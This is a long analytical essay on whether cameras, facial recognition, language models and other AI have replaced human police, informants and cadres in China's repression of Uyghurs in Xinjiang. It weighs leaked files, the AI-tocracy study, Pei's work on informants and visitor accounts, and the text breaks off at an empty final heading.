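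Nobody outside knows how the source of the Xinjiang Papers chose the documents, and someone who wanted to incriminate the leadership would naturally pick dramatic ones. Ramzy and Buckley think Wang may have gone further than any other official, so his case doesn't show how most county leaders behaved. Still, the documents are probably genuine. The hacked police files include a full copy of one of them, so that document leaked by two separate routes. The China Project's *Rare leaked documents detail China’s abuse of Muslims in Xinjiang* reports that the Chinese government did not deny that the papers were valid.

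The first leaks appeared in 2019, two years after the camps began to fill, which was too late to prevent most of the detentions. The authorities tried to make further leaks harder. In October 2019 they ordered local governments to move files to secure databases and offline systems, and Zhang says that in early 2020 they told security forces to destroy every file on the camps.

### Whether human enforcers held the government back

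One could conclude that relying on people restrained the repression. Wang released thousands of detainees, minders went home early, officials rushed through their checks, and insiders told the world what was happening. Machines would have done none of this unless somebody had designed them to, so replacing people would remove that restraint.

The evidence also suggests that enforcers' reluctance was already a weak check on repression. Jiang helped to arrest hundreds of people and believes that none of them had committed a crime. Zhang became increasingly reluctant to enter villagers' homes and search their messages, but he kept doing it. According to Zenz's analysis of the hacked files, the authorities in Konasheher, a county in Kashgar prefecture, held more than 12 per cent of adults from ethnic minorities in camps, detention centres or prisons.

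For junior enforcers, the bleaker conclusion seems right, at least in normal times. The government hired people it had reason to distrust, gave some only a few weeks of training, and got them to put hoods on their neighbours. Cameras helped by making it riskier to show kindness to a detainee. But the threat of detention probably mattered more, and the government also used informers, loyalty tests, officials from elsewhere and thousands of party investigations. Rulers had most of these tools long before computers, so Xinjiang is only weak evidence that technology made loyalty unnecessary.

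Fear may also stop keeping enforcers obedient when a government is in danger. The East German precincts that ignored Honecker's order in October 1989 had obeyed for decades. Xinjiang's enforcers have never had much reason to think that the government in Beijing might fall, so their obedience shows little about how they would act if it were close to falling. A ruler who replaced them with machines would gain more in a crisis than from day to day, because people who had obeyed out of fear might suddenly refuse in a crisis.

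It also matters which people the machines replace. If software had done Baimurat's work, there would have been one fewer witness, but Wang could still have released 7,000 people, because his power came from deciding who stayed in the camps. If a central system had made those decisions and local leaders could not override it, the strongest known check in Xinjiang would have been removed, even if the guards were still human.

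## Evidence from the rest of China on technology and police numbers

A group of economists compared places across China that bought different amounts of surveillance technology at different times. They found that police forces that bought more facial-recognition AI hired slightly fewer officers the following year. This is the strongest statistical evidence that surveillance technology replaces enforcers. Xinjiang's records can't show how many people the government would have hired there without its technology, and this comparison comes closer. But the effect is small and uncertain, and police hiring data leave out most of the people who keep watch for the Chinese state, because they aren't police officers.

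### Using the weather to study unrest

In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues studied whether AI helps China's government stay in control. From 2,997,105 contracts that governments at all levels signed between 2013 and 2019, they identified 28,023 in which police and other security bodies bought from companies on a list of 7,837 facial-recognition firms. One police department in Heilongjiang, a north-eastern province, ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people.

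Beraja and colleagues measured unrest using GDELT, a project that extracts events from news reports by computer. It recorded 9,267 events in China between 2014 and 2020. Only about a quarter were protests. The rest were public demands, such as calls for a leader to go, and threats, such as of a boycott. The figures on police hiring came from a company that helps people find public-sector jobs. The researchers sorted those jobs into field work, such as patrols, and desk work, then compared prefectures, the level of government between a province and a county.

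Police tend to buy AI where they expect trouble. A simple comparison might therefore find the most unrest in the places with the most AI, even if the AI had prevented a lot of it. Weather helps get around this problem because the police can't influence it. Storms can cause hardship and anger, but they can also make it harder for crowds to gather or for police to respond. Beraja and colleagues took 18 weather measures, such as thunder, rain and visibility, and used a statistical procedure to pick the combinations that best predicted unrest. Weather predicted little on its own and mattered mainly on days when there was also unrest elsewhere in China.

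They first used these predictions to check that unrest leads police to buy AI. A rise in unrest of one standard deviation (a measure of how far places typically are from the average) led to 0.2 standard deviations more AI contracts in the next quarter, and to nearly 0.4 when they counted only the unrest that the weather could explain. They then compared how much unrest similar weather caused in prefectures with different amounts of police AI. Weather that tends to cause unrest had a quarter less effect in a prefecture with one standard deviation more police AI.

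Combining AI with cameras worked better still. Beraja and colleagues say it halved the effect of the weather, though the figures in their table imply a reduction of slightly more than 60 per cent. Cameras alone made no measurable difference, which fits the numbers from Urumqi, where the staff could not have watched most of the footage.

AI bought by banks, hospitals and schools did not have this effect, so it's unlikely that places with modern governments were simply calmer. The result also hardly changed when Beraja and colleagues allowed for recent police hiring. But the amount of AI, unlike the weather, was not random. A local government that bought AI after a protest may also have recruited more informants, and their effect would be counted as the AI's. The effect was about a third for protests and close to zero for public demands. This is roughly what one would expect from a technology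 that identifies faces in a crowd, although the estimate for demands is very imprecise.

### Six fewer recruits

The evidence on hiring is much thinner. These are the main estimates for a prefecture with one standard deviation more police AI, with the standard error (a measure of uncertainty) in brackets:

| Outcome | Estimate | In plain terms |
|---|---|---|
| Police hires a year later | −0.072 (0.039) | About 6 fewer, compared with an average of 59 |
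| Share of desk jobs among new hires | +0.047 (0.020) | About 5 percentage points higher |
| Effect of unrest-prone weather | −0.227 (0.115), from 0.918 | A quarter smaller |
| Effect of the same weather, with AI and cameras combined | −0.569 (0.228), from 0.911 | About three fifths smaller |

The fall in hiring, which Beraja and colleagues call significant, is statistically significant only at the ten per cent level. If AI had no effect on hiring, chance alone would produce a result at least this strong about one time in 15. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 13 fewer recruits to practically no change.

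The rise in the share of desk jobs is a firmer result, and it helps show which workers the AI replaced. Normally, about 44 per cent of new recruits went to desk jobs, or 26 out of 59 in the average prefecture. With more AI, the average prefecture would hire 53 people and give desk jobs to 48 or 49 per cent of them, which is still about 26. The share therefore rises because police hire six fewer people for the street, while the number of desk recruits stays about the same. This calculation assumes that the average share applies to the average prefecture. Beraja and colleagues think that AI can do some of the work of patrol officers, but that police still need desk officers to analyse its output.

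The hiring estimate compares each prefecture with itself in other years, without using the weather. It allows for changes in population and government revenue, but other explanations remain. A police department that got extra money after a protest might have hired people and bought AI in the same year, and then needed fewer recruits the next. Or the AI may have used up money that would otherwise have paid salaries, so that the department lost officers whether or not the AI could do their work. The estimate could also understate how many jobs AI replaced, because unrest leads police to buy AI and probably makes them want more officers too.

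The cost of high-tech policing is a good reason to take the budget explanation seriously. Pei told Cheung (2024), in *Minxin Pei on China’s Surveillance State*, that people are wrong to think it saves money. Cameras need constant cleaning because the country is dusty, and the equipment needs regular upgrades. Local governments pay for about 85 per cent of domestic security, so a police chief may well have to choose between a new system and new staff.

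Hiring is also a poor guide to total staff. China has about two million uniformed police, or some 5,800 for each of the 344 prefectures in the study. Six fewer recruits is a tenth of one per cent of that, and six fewer every year for a decade would make the force only one per cent smaller. If three per cent of officers leave each year, as Zenz assumed for Xinjiang, the average prefecture needs about 175 recruits a year to stay the same size. The data show 59, so they probably miss a large part of police hiring.

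### Why the result is hard to apply to Xinjiang

The regional government signed almost 40 per cent of Xinjiang's public security AI contracts. Beraja and colleagues left contracts by provincial-level governments, such as this one, out of their main analysis, so a prefecture in Xinjiang could rely heavily on a regional system and still seem to have very little AI. For the hiring estimate, they also capped the number of contracts at the threshold for the top five per cent of buyers, so all prefectures above that threshold are treated as having bought the same amount.

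The hiring data probably leave out most auxiliaries too. Beraja and colleagues describe the posts as police officers' jobs, without mentioning auxiliaries. The totals also suggest this. An average of 59 hires in each of 2,672 yearly records comes to about 158,000 for all of China over the whole period, whereas Xinjiang alone advertised 97,629 police posts in Chen's first year, most of them for auxiliaries. Yuchtman, Beraja and colleagues (2023) published the data and programs in *Replication Data for: 'AI-tocracy'*, so other researchers could check which posts the data include.

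The missing data on auxiliaries, the group that matters most in Xinjiang, could completely change what the result means. Auxiliaries do the most routine work, such as checking identity cards, so AI may have replaced more of them than of regular officers. But a department with a new stream of alerts might have hired cheap auxiliaries to follow them up instead of a few expensive officers. Its official hiring would then fall while its total staff grew.

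The unrest data are also less reliable for Xinjiang. Beraja and colleagues argue that Chinese censors mostly leave reports of local unrest alone, and they found similar totals in other sources. But it is hard to believe that censors treated reports of a Uyghur protest in 2017 as leniently as they may treat reports of a wage dispute in Guangdong. Xinjiang also has only 14 of China's prefectures, so it could be a complete exception without much effect on the national averages.

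If the result did apply to Xinjiang, six fewer recruits per prefecture would be too few to notice among the roughly 7,000 police posts that the average prefecture there advertised in Chen's first year. If AI instead reduced hiring by the same percentage as elsewhere, about ten per cent, the region would have advertised some 11,000 more posts without it, but the build-up would have looked much the same. Xinjiang's hiring surge therefore doesn't refute *AI-tocracy*, because AI could have replaced thousands of workers there while the government hired tens of thousands of others.

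### The people who aren't police

Pei's *The Sentinel State* covers people whom the police data leave out. He had planned a book on repression in general, but that was too broad, and press reports about China's high-tech surveillance led him to narrow the subject. He told China Leadership Monitor he had then concluded that "the backbone of the system actually is labor and organization". His main sources are the yearbooks and local histories that most of China's nearly 3,000 counties publish, in which officials describe their achievements. Most data on the surveillance system are hard to find, but some sensitive details slip into these books, and Pei pieced them together over time.

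Pei estimates from these disclosures that 0.7 to 1.1 per cent of the population, or 9.8 to 15.4 million people, are informants of the most common kind, called *xinxiyuan*. That is five to eight times the number of uniformed police, excluding the informants the police recruit themselves. At the same rate, Xinjiang would have 180,000 to 280,000 *xinxiyuan*, well above Zenz's estimate of 113,000 police. Xinjiang's true number could be higher, because the government watched the region more closely than other places.

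Still, 15 million informants are not the same as 15 million enforcers. Pei told Cheung that only about three per cent of what the *xinxiyuan* report is "enemy intelligence", for example on dissidents or followers of Falun Gong, a banned spiritual movement. The rest covers what is going on in society, which lets the government spot trouble early. Most informants are unpaid, and some may report very little. The numbers may also be too high, because officials use yearbooks to boast.

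A police history from Shaanxi province gives a rare breakdown of what the police's own informants do. About ten per cent infiltrate criminal gangs, dissident groups and underground churches. Another 40 per cent watch places such as railway stations, libraries and shopping malls, and the remaining half pass on whatever they happen to hear. Cameras can do much of the work of watching a railway station but can't infiltrate a group. If the breakdown holds for other provinces, technology might replace a large minority of these informants but not the infiltrators, who are the most valuable.

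Pei's case for labour also rests on the work of tracking people on the government's blacklists. Between 7.3 and 12.7 million people are on them, including persistent petitioners, former soldiers and members of ethnic minorities. Local officials and informants have to find these people and confirm where they are, and Pei thinks the system could become overwhelmed if another one per cent of the population turned to protest. A mostly automated system could presumably handle that increase without much difficulty. In Xinjiang the authorities went far beyond the point at which Pei expects trouble by sending in huge numbers of extra people.

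Xinjiang's grid management was unusually labour-intensive. Under the national model, one attendant covers a grid of about 1,000 people, walking around with a phone app and reporting anything from rubbish to signs of unrest. Urumqi had about 14 people, some of them part-time volunteers, for each grid of some 560 residents, so the city did not use its technology to manage with fewer people than other places.

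The yearbooks are probably least informative about minorities. Pei (2024), in *Piercing the Veil of Secrecy*, explains that the police do most of China's domestic political spying, while the Ministry of State Security has a smaller role that includes spying on ethnic minorities and people with suspected foreign connections. Many Uyghurs would interest the ministry on both grounds, but county officials have little reason to list its work in them among their own achievements.

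The party says it wants ordinary people to do much of this work. In 1963 Mao Zedong praised the town of Fengqiao, in Zhejiang province, where residents watched and reformed supposed class enemies themselves instead of leaving them to higher authorities. Xi Jinping has revived the "Fengqiao experience" as a model for settling disputes locally before they grow. A slogan is weak evidence of how many people a government employs, but this one suggests that the party values neighbourhood staff for more than watching residents. They can also calm a quarrel or put pressure on a family, so better cameras would not give the party a reason to get rid of them.

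### Selling the technology without the party

Pei expects other dictators to gain less from Chinese technology than China does. They can buy the cameras and software, which will help them, but "they cannot import the CCP", the Chinese Communist Party. Most other governments don't have party cells in so many workplaces and villages, or so much control over people's careers, so they can't easily recruit millions of volunteers to inform on their neighbours.

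Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025), in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, found that China exports far more surveillance AI than any other country. Autocracies and weak democracies are especially likely to buy it from China after unrest at home, and these purchases tend to coincide with a wider decline in their institutions. This doesn't contradict Pei, who never claimed that the technology was useless or unwanted. The trade figures show purchases rather than their effects, and a government that is already becoming more repressive may buy AI for that reason.

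These buyers are in some ways a better test of the claim about AI than China is. A ruler without a disciplined party has few reliable agents, so he has the most to gain from a machine that could replace them. If Chinese systems let such rulers suppress protests about as well as China does, that would seriously weaken Pei's argument. If the systems mostly fail without a large organisation to support them, then this kind of AI depends on loyal people more than it replaces them.

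### Known suspects and unknown ones

*AI-tocracy* and *The Sentinel State* don't really conflict over the number of workers. Beraja and colleagues measured how police recruitment changed when a prefecture bought somewhat more facial recognition, while Pei described who does the work in the system as a whole. A system that depends on millions of people can still need slightly fewer of them when its machines improve. Beraja and colleagues say they don't think AI is the main source of China's political stability, and Pei told Cheung that technology makes China's surveillance much more powerful than the Stasi's.

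*The Limits of Authoritarian AI* helps to explain why technology reduces the number of people needed for some tasks but not others. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) argue that AI is good at recognising a person whom the state already suspects and much worse at finding unknown opponents among millions of ordinary people. They give the example of a 99 per cent accurate system in a population where one person in 10,000 is a real threat. In a city of a million, it would catch 99 of the 100 threats and wrongly flag about 10,000 other people. If officers have to check each alert, the alerts pile up and the government loses the speed that the system was meant to provide.

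Anastasopoulos and Lian overstate the problem when they say that no amount of computing power can change this. With 99.99 per cent accuracy, the same system would wrongly flag only about 100 people, and half of its alerts would be right. But they are more convincing when they point out that people change their behaviour to avoid detection and local officials manipulate the data, which makes such accuracy hard to reach. For now, this plausibly explains both findings. Cameras that look for known faces can replace some patrols, while searching for unknown enemies creates work for the people who have to follow up the alerts in person.

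The balance could also have changed since 2019, when the contract data in *AI-tocracy* end. Weber (2025), in *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State*, responds directly to Pei. He agrees that intimidation works best when a person comes to the door and that robots don't yet make such visits. But he describes language models that search hundreds of thousands of cameras for someone in a green hoodie, or advise police on where to send patrols and how many officers they need. These are desk jobs, which AI didn't seem to replace in the earlier data. Weber shows which jobs AI could replace next, but he gives no figures for police staff, and much of his evidence comes from product launches and plans.

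Weber also expects AI to weaken local officials. National leaders want to see data straight from the cameras instead of relying on reports from layers of bureaucrats who play down riots and exaggerate their successes. If this worked, the government would gain more control over its agents even if it employed just as many. But in Weber's account, information from Tibet still had to pass through those layers, although Beijing and neighbouring Hebei already shared a system.

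During the pandemic, people in China had health codes on their phones, and a red code could stop them from travelling or even leaving home. When a banking scandal broke out in Henan province in 2022, local officials reportedly turned depositors' codes red to keep them from travelling to protest, according to Anastasopoulos and Lian. This meant the police didn't have to find and stop each depositor, but it worked only because guards and station staff across the country were already checking codes and turning people away.

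## Whether staffing fell as the technology matured

By 2021 many of Xinjiang's checkpoints and street-corner police stations had disappeared, while the government kept firm control of the region. Nobody outside the government knows whether it employed fewer people, because the last good estimate of police numbers is for 2017. Better software could explain how it kept control with fewer checkpoints and stations, but long prison sentences, fear and a shift from street checks to home visits explain it at least as well. Many cameras and face scanners also disappeared, and a government that was replacing people with machines would have had little reason to remove them.

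### What disappeared from the streets

A young auxiliary from northern Xinjiang told Bitter Winter, a magazine about religious freedom in China, that each convenience police station in Urumqi had more than 20 officers and that the stations worked in groups of four (常, 2020, *新疆警務人員隨時盤查關押維族人 警察揭轉化營如何防洩密*). If one station raised the alarm, the other three sent about 50 officers, and anyone who took more than a minute to arrive could expect punishment.

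An Associated Press reporter who returned to the region in 2021, three years after an earlier visit, found that many checkpoints and police stations were gone, along with the armoured vehicles, most of the razor wire and many of the cameras on overhead poles. The reporter also saw Uyghur teenagers flirting at rollerblading rinks.

Later visitors to the cities saw much the same. A traveller interviewed in Global Voices' *How China is trying to turn Xinjiang from concentration camp into tourist paradise* (2024) went in 2019 and again in 2023. On the second trip, the traveller saw no checkpoints between cities and no face scanners in parks and markets. In 2019 guards had turned the traveller back on the road to Upal, a town near Kashgar, but in 2023 the traveller got there by taxi without trouble. An article in Fair Observer from about January 2024 reports a seven-day trip to four cities without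 a single checkpoint. The article was written to dispute Western coverage of Xinjiang, but on this point it matches the accounts of reporters without that aim.

None of these visitors counted anything, and they mostly saw cities. The Associated Press (AP) reporter found tighter control deep in the countryside, where a Han cadre interrupted a conversation with an old man and told the villagers to say they knew nothing. The authorities could still find plenty of staff when they wanted them. A dozen cars followed the AP reporter through Aksu at four in the morning. In Kashgar the same year, Reuters journalists left their hotel by a back gate, and within an hour somebody had put barbed wire across it. Foreign journalists attract far more attention than ordinary residents, so these cases don't show how many people the authorities used on a normal day.

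The missing cameras are evidence against the idea that machines replaced people, because in that case the guards should have gone and the cameras stayed. The police may have switched to smaller cameras or relied more on tracking phones. A face scanner at a market gate may also need a guard beside it, so removing the scanner would remove the need for the guard. Visitors can't see such changes, but what they did see looks more like a government that had cut back on street surveillance of every kind.

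### No count after 2017

Carrdus was still relying on the 2017 estimate of police numbers in December 2023, which suggests that nobody had produced a better one by then. The auxiliary who spoke to Bitter Winter put the number of law enforcement staff in Urumqi at over 100,000. That is almost as many as Zenz's estimate for the police in the whole region, so the figure may include paramilitaries, visiting police or volunteers, or may be a rumour. It is too unreliable to use as a baseline for measuring later changes in staffing.

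The closure of a police station also doesn't show what happened to its staff. If a third of the 7,500 convenience police stations closed, and each had the 12 auxiliaries mentioned in the job adverts, the government would have had 30,000 people to dismiss or move to other work. It could also have let the force shrink slowly by not replacing people who left. With no new recruits, and with three per cent leaving each year as Zenz assumes, the force would have fallen from 113,000 police in 2017 to about 89,000 by 2025, a drop of more than a fifth without any police being replaced by machines.

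Some jobs may have stayed empty because the government couldn't find people it trusted. The same auxiliary said that the police, courts and prosecutors were always short of staff, mainly because more than nine in ten Uyghurs failed the political vetting. This is hard to reconcile with recruitment in Kashgar in 2015 and 2016, when most of the new auxiliaries were Uyghurs. The vetting may have become stricter, or he may have been thinking of regular officers. If he was right about the shortage, a smaller force could mean that Xinjiang had run out of acceptable recruits.

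Carrdus cites an April 2023 article about a plan by the Ministry of Public Security to put a "Xinjiang-style" police station in every village or urban grid in China by the end of 2025. The comparison with Xinjiang comes from the article's title, and a plan doesn't prove that more police were hired. But planning thousands more stations suggests that the ministry didn't think software had made local police posts obsolete.

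There are no later figures for the Fanghuiju teams or the officials who stay in people's homes either. The number of enforcers in Xinjiang may have fallen a great deal, slightly or not at all since 2019.

### How far control held

The test also requires that control stayed as tight as before, and in some ways it clearly did. Human Rights Watch (2025) found that the government still severely restricted Uyghurs who wanted to travel abroad. Uyghurs in other parts of China had to report regularly to the local police, according to the Associated Press, and many in Xinjiang could not leave the region.

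Travel controls require little labour. An office can refuse someone a passport without sending an officer to the house, and a computer can stop that person from buying a ticket. If a government relied more on such controls, it could manage with fewer people on the street, and technology would then be saving labour. But passports restricted travel long before the IJOP, so the technology involved may be quite old.

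In other ways, the government had relaxed its controls. It had reopened some mosques for limited hours, and the traveller who couldn't reach Upal in 2019 was able to in 2023. With fewer rules to enforce, the government would need fewer enforcers even if its software hadn't changed.

The Associated Press found that at least three former camps had become apartments or offices, but it also found large permanent detention facilities in the countryside. In July 2023, AFP reporters visited 15 suspected detention sites, according to a report published by VOA. Ten seemed to be in use, and five were empty, with signs that their security fittings had been removed. The reporters could not get inside or identify any prisoners. Fifteen sites are too few to estimate how many people were detained, but they suggest that the government had closed some sites and kept others, and those in use still needed guards.

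### What the government was still building

The government kept investing in surveillance after the checkpoints began to disappear. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit research group, describes a 2024 contract for a system that tracks the movements, meals and curfew compliance of students at a vocational school in Yanqi, a county in central Xinjiang. The school belongs to the Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps.

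According to Kondi (2026) in *Hardwired Repression*, the school agreed in October 2024 to pay 796,900 RMB (about $113,000) for a system due to be ready by March 2025. It has 15 face-recognition devices, ten at building entrances and five in the cafeteria, and each can recognise a face in under a fifth of a second. If a student misses the curfew, the system automatically sends an alert with a photograph and the student's details.

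This could replace people quite easily. The contract cost as much as employing 14 people for a year at the average auxiliary's wage in 2017. If the equipment lasts five years and needs little maintenance, it only has to do the work of three people to pay for itself, and counting students into a dormitory every night could well take that many. But the documents don't show whether the school let anyone go. Someone also has to look for any student who sets off an alert, and a teacher who used to overlook a late arrival may now have to report it.

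China Telecom, a state-owned company, had at least four data centres in the region in March 2026, in Aksu, Urumqi, Hami and Korla. Kondi also cites a Bloomberg analysis of plans by Chinese companies to install more than 115,000 Nvidia AI chips in Xinjiang and neighbouring Qinghai. Much of this computing power may have nothing to do with the police. The most expensive contract Kondi found between China Telecom's Xinjiang branch and the Corps was for a medical insurance platform. She found her cases by searching about 420,000 approved projects for mentions of data centres, and warns against generalising from them.

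Street policing had already declined by 2021, before Beijing launched its national programme of data centre building in 2022 and before the Yanqi contract in 2024, so these projects can't have caused the decline. Older systems such as the IJOP could have, but they were already running in 2017, when the government was hiring as fast as it could. For the substitution theory to hold, the IJOP must have improved a great deal between 2017 and 2021, or the police must have taken several years to learn how to manage with fewer people. Both are possible, but there is no direct evidence for either.

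### Prison and fear

The timing fits prison much better. Grose, in *The Patient Labor of Assimilation*, gives the official number of people Xinjiang prosecuted each year:

| Year | People prosecuted | Share of the five-year total |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 215,823 | 40% |
| 2018 | 135,546 | 25% |
| 2019 | 96,596 | 18% |
| 2020 | 48,258 | 9% |
| 2021 | 44,603 | 8% |

In total, 540,826 people were prosecuted, and Chinese courts convict almost everyone they try. Grose cites a 2025 estimate by Rian Thum that 459,234 people with sentences of five years or more were still in custody. The estimate relies on limited samples of sentences, so the exact number is doubtful, but it is surely in the hundreds of thousands. By the time visitors noticed that the checkpoints were gone, the government had locked up most of the people it was going to prosecute.

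Guarding prisoners may not take many staff. At two hours of staff time a week for each prisoner, the rate assumed for the invented town, 459,234 prisoners would need about 18,000 staff. At five hours, they would need 46,000, about half as many as the convenience police stations were supposed to employ. Real prisons sometimes operated with very few staff. Grose quotes a prison service's account of an officer from Shanxi who was responsible for more than 2,000 detainees during six months at a prison in Hotan in 2018, when the number of inmates was rising quickly.

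A government can save labour without new technology by imprisoning the people it worries about and watching everyone else less closely. But checkpoints stopped everybody, and even if all the prisoners were Turkic Muslims, they would make up only about one in 28 of the region's 13 million Turkic Muslims. The rest would still have to pass through the checkpoints. Imprisonment therefore explains the decline in staffing only if the government thought that it had already caught the people it was looking for, or that the rest were too frightened to cause trouble.

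Fear was widespread in 2021. After men following an Associated Press reporter visited a shop, the cashier made a zipping motion across her mouth and ran out. An elderly Han shopkeeper said approvingly that Uyghurs "don't dare do anything around here anymore".

But the authorities apparently doubted that this fear would last. In early 2023, according to *Xinjiang's Repression of Uyghurs Has Evolved, Not Ended*, they gave officials in the south quotas for detaining people for up to 15 days. The officials searched the past ten years of residents' lives for offences, and people could be detained for missing a weekly flag-raising ceremony or owning dumbbells. This account comes mainly from Zhang, the former officer from Hotan, though Zenz also interviewed people who described a wave of detentions in Urumqi after protests against pandemic lockdowns.

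The government can frighten many more households with the same number of guards if it uses short detentions instead of long ones. Guarding one person for a year takes about as much work as guarding 24 people for 15 days each, although the short detentions require more arrests and paperwork. A force that switched from year-long internment to short detentions could therefore shrink considerably even if its software never improved.

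### Tourists, new leaders and tight budgets

The government also wanted Xinjiang to look normal, and armoured vehicles and razor wire are bad for tourism. The BBC's *300 million tourists just visited China's stunning Xinjiang region* (2025) mentions some 200 international hotels already open or planned. *科技赋能文化 冰雪魅力升温* (张, 2026), a state media report, puts visits over the 2026 Spring Festival holiday at 9.24 million.

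The change can't have been necessary for tourism, however. Kashgar had 4.14 million tourists in the first nine months of 2018, according to local figures in Hong Kong Free Press (2019), when its streets were still full of police. The government may have become more ambitious about tourism or, as the Associated Press suggests, more sensitive to foreign criticism and sanctions.

Cities probably have the best cameras and software, so machines would replace police there first. The contrast between relaxed cities and tightly controlled villages therefore doesn't prove the tourism explanation. A better test would compare two cities with similar technology, only one of which attracts tourists. If police disappeared from both, tourism would look much less important.

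Zenz attributes part of the change to Ma Xingrui, who succeeded Chen Quanguo as party secretary in December 2021 and abolished the most visible police tactics. But the Associated Press had already reported the missing checkpoints in October 2021, so Ma may have sped up the change but didn't start it. Beijing replaced Ma with Chen Xiaojiang in July 2025, and the party has since expelled Ma for corruption, according to Uyghur Human Rights Project's *The Uyghur Reader*. The accounts of street policing date from before Chen Xiaojiang took over, so they don't show whether he brought back the checkpoints. If he did, that would show how much depends on the leader's choice.

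Staffing may also have fallen because local governments ran short of money. Xinjiang's spending on domestic security almost doubled in 2017, and few local governments could sustain that for long. Tight budgets would also help explain why cameras disappeared along with police, since cameras are expensive to maintain. County police may have been unable to pay their auxiliaries even though the government found money for data centres. Without spending figures for later years, this is only a guess.

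### From the street to the home

The most direct evidence about enforcers' work after 2019 comes from the villages and suggests that they were still very busy. Zhang says that in 2023 cadres repeatedly visited the homes of people who refused the jobs the state assigned them. Officials also summoned reluctant villagers to meetings every day, sometimes until two or three in the morning. Guards stood outside one of the few remaining mosques around the clock to keep people out. Keeping even one guard there at all times would take more than three people working 50-hour weeks. A camera could have recorded anyone who went in, but the authorities evidently wanted somebody there to stop them.

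The labour programmes also create a lot of work for cadres. In a diary quoted by Grose, the cadre Shao Xiangli wrote in 2018 that he and the village party secretary had gone through the employment of 454 people one by one until their "heads were spinning". They still couldn't meet the quota. Officials reported a record 3.4 million labour transfers in 2025. Not every transfer takes as much effort as those in Shao's village, but software alone can hardly run the programme.

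Some of the supervision has moved into schools. In Niya, a southern county where over 90 per cent of registered residents are Uyghur, about 28 per cent of primary pupils and more than 60 per cent of lower secondary pupils boarded in 2024. Teachers and dormitory staff supervise boarders all day but aren't counted as police. The schools also have other purposes, such as teaching Chinese, so not all their staff should be counted as enforcers. But if the state has replaced some of its surveillance of families at checkpoints with supervision of their children at school, a fall in police numbers overstates how much labour it has saved.

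This makes a shift of policing into homes and institutions a serious alternative to the explanation that technology replaced staff. It is also the explanation a visitor is most likely to miss, because visitors see empty street corners but not midnight meetings in village offices. The evidence from the villages is thin, because Zhang served in only one part of Hotan and left the police in 2023. It shows that labour-intensive control survived in at least one place, but not that it grew by as much as street policing declined.

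### Records that could settle the matter

Several of these explanations could be true together, and most of them predict fewer police on the street. They differ in what else should have happened:

| Explanation | What would support it | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| Software replaced people | Staff fell first where new systems arrived, and other work didn't grow to match | No staffing figures by place or task |
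| Prison | Police return when large numbers of prisoners come home | Timing of prosecutions fits, but no evidence yet from releases |
| Fear | Fewer alerts and offences even where the police have little technology | Witnesses describe fear, but the leaked alert records end in 2019 |
| Tourism | Street police disappear from tourist towns but not from similar towns without tourists | Cities look more relaxed than villages, which also fits substitution |
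| New leaders | Policing changes soon after a new party secretary arrives | The decline began before Ma took over |
| Tight budgets | Counties with less money cut both staff and equipment | Some cameras disappeared, but spending data are missing |
| Home visits and institutions | Village teams and school staff grow as checkpoints close | Heavy village work in 2023, but no totals |

The most useful record would be a new count of job adverts like Zenz and Leibold's, together with the wages that counties budgeted for auxiliaries. Adverts alone wouldn't be enough, since a force can shrink without advertising or dismissing anyone. The count would also have to include cadres, because a government that cut police numbers but sent office workers to the villages would otherwise seem to have saved labour when it hadn't.

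The prison explanation may soon be tested. In the available data, the average sentence in 2017 was 9.24 years, so someone who received it that year would be due for release in 2026 or early 2027. Many others will stay in prison much longer, and the authorities could find reasons to hold people past their release dates. But if large numbers return home and the police stations stay closed, the government must have some other way of watching them, and it will matter a great deal whether it uses cameras or cadres in their homes.

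## Which enforcement tasks current AI can take over

Current AI can probably do most of the flagging, much of the paperwork in investigations and part of the supervision of staff. Nobody has shown that it can search a home, arrest someone who resists or run a prison without guards. A government building Xinjiang's system today would probably need fewer camera monitors, street patrols and Uyghur-speaking staff than in 2017. It would still need people for home visits and detention, which took far more labour than the computer's alerts.

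Test results and police purchases can overstate how far AI has taken over enforcement tasks, because neither shows that a system works in daily use. Robots can do well in tests that leave out the hard parts of police work, and police forces can buy software that they hardly use. Even a machine that works well may be doing something nobody did before. The accounts of Chinese projects below don't give staff numbers from before and after, so the evidence that the technology works is stronger than the evidence that it saves labour.

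### Watching cameras and reading messages

Software can now monitor cameras for particular events when no human has time to watch them. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, describes a 2023 purchasing document from Zhangjiang, a town in Shanghai. The town wanted software that would monitor 2,300 video feeds, find illegally parked vehicles, raise an alarm when a crowd gathered and enforce some minor rules by itself. The document promised that this would "completely overturn" manual monitoring. Buyers and sellers of software often make such promises, and it isn't clear how the automatic enforcement works in practice.

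There is better evidence that the police can find people who try to hide. During the 2022 protests against China's pandemic lockdowns, the authorities tracked down and visited protesters who had covered their faces and never spoken to the police. This weakens Pei's argument that a target can escape the technology by putting on a mask. But somebody still had to go to the protesters' homes and warn them. In 2020, software in Hangzhou, in eastern China, matched a man on the street to a known fugitive, and officers arrested him within 17 minutes.

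Both cases predate the spread of large language models. An if-then rule like the IJOP's can find everyone who called a foreign number, but a language model can detect a coded reference in the conversation and explain why it looks suspicious. Hangzhou added a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to its city data system in February 2025, and many local police forces announced similar steps that year. Ryan and colleagues think these uses are still at an early stage.

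Automation is further along in censorship, where AI now does much of the work on China's internet and can delete a banned post within seconds. Companies still need human censors to judge satire, coded speech and new political sensitivities, and Ryan and colleagues also reviewed more than 100 adverts for these jobs. The adverts can't show how many censors the companies would have hired without AI. Some censors also report the software's mistakes to the engineers, which helps to automate their own jobs. If police analysts did the same, their numbers might shrink over time, even if a new system created work for them at first.

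A Han officer in Xinjiang who can't read Uyghur needs a Uyghur colleague or informer, and the government distrusts many of these people. A language model that handled Uyghur well would reduce that dependence. Ryan and colleagues found that DeepSeek and most other commercial models handled it poorly, because there was little money in serving so few speakers. The state has therefore paid for the work itself. A laboratory that the education ministry set up in 2023 at Minzu University in Beijing develops models in Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean. The laboratory wants to build a platform that monitors public opinion in those languages and warns the authorities of trouble.

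Companies were still advertising in 2025 for censors who could read Uyghur and Tibetan, which suggests that research on automating this work had not yet produced a replacement for them. But that year DeepSeek launched a government service platform for Khorgos, a city on Xinjiang's border with Kazakhstan, that can reportedly understand and answer questions in Uyghur. The language barrier is probably falling quickly, though answering questions about permits is easier than spotting a veiled political remark.

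### A warning system for Uyghur travellers

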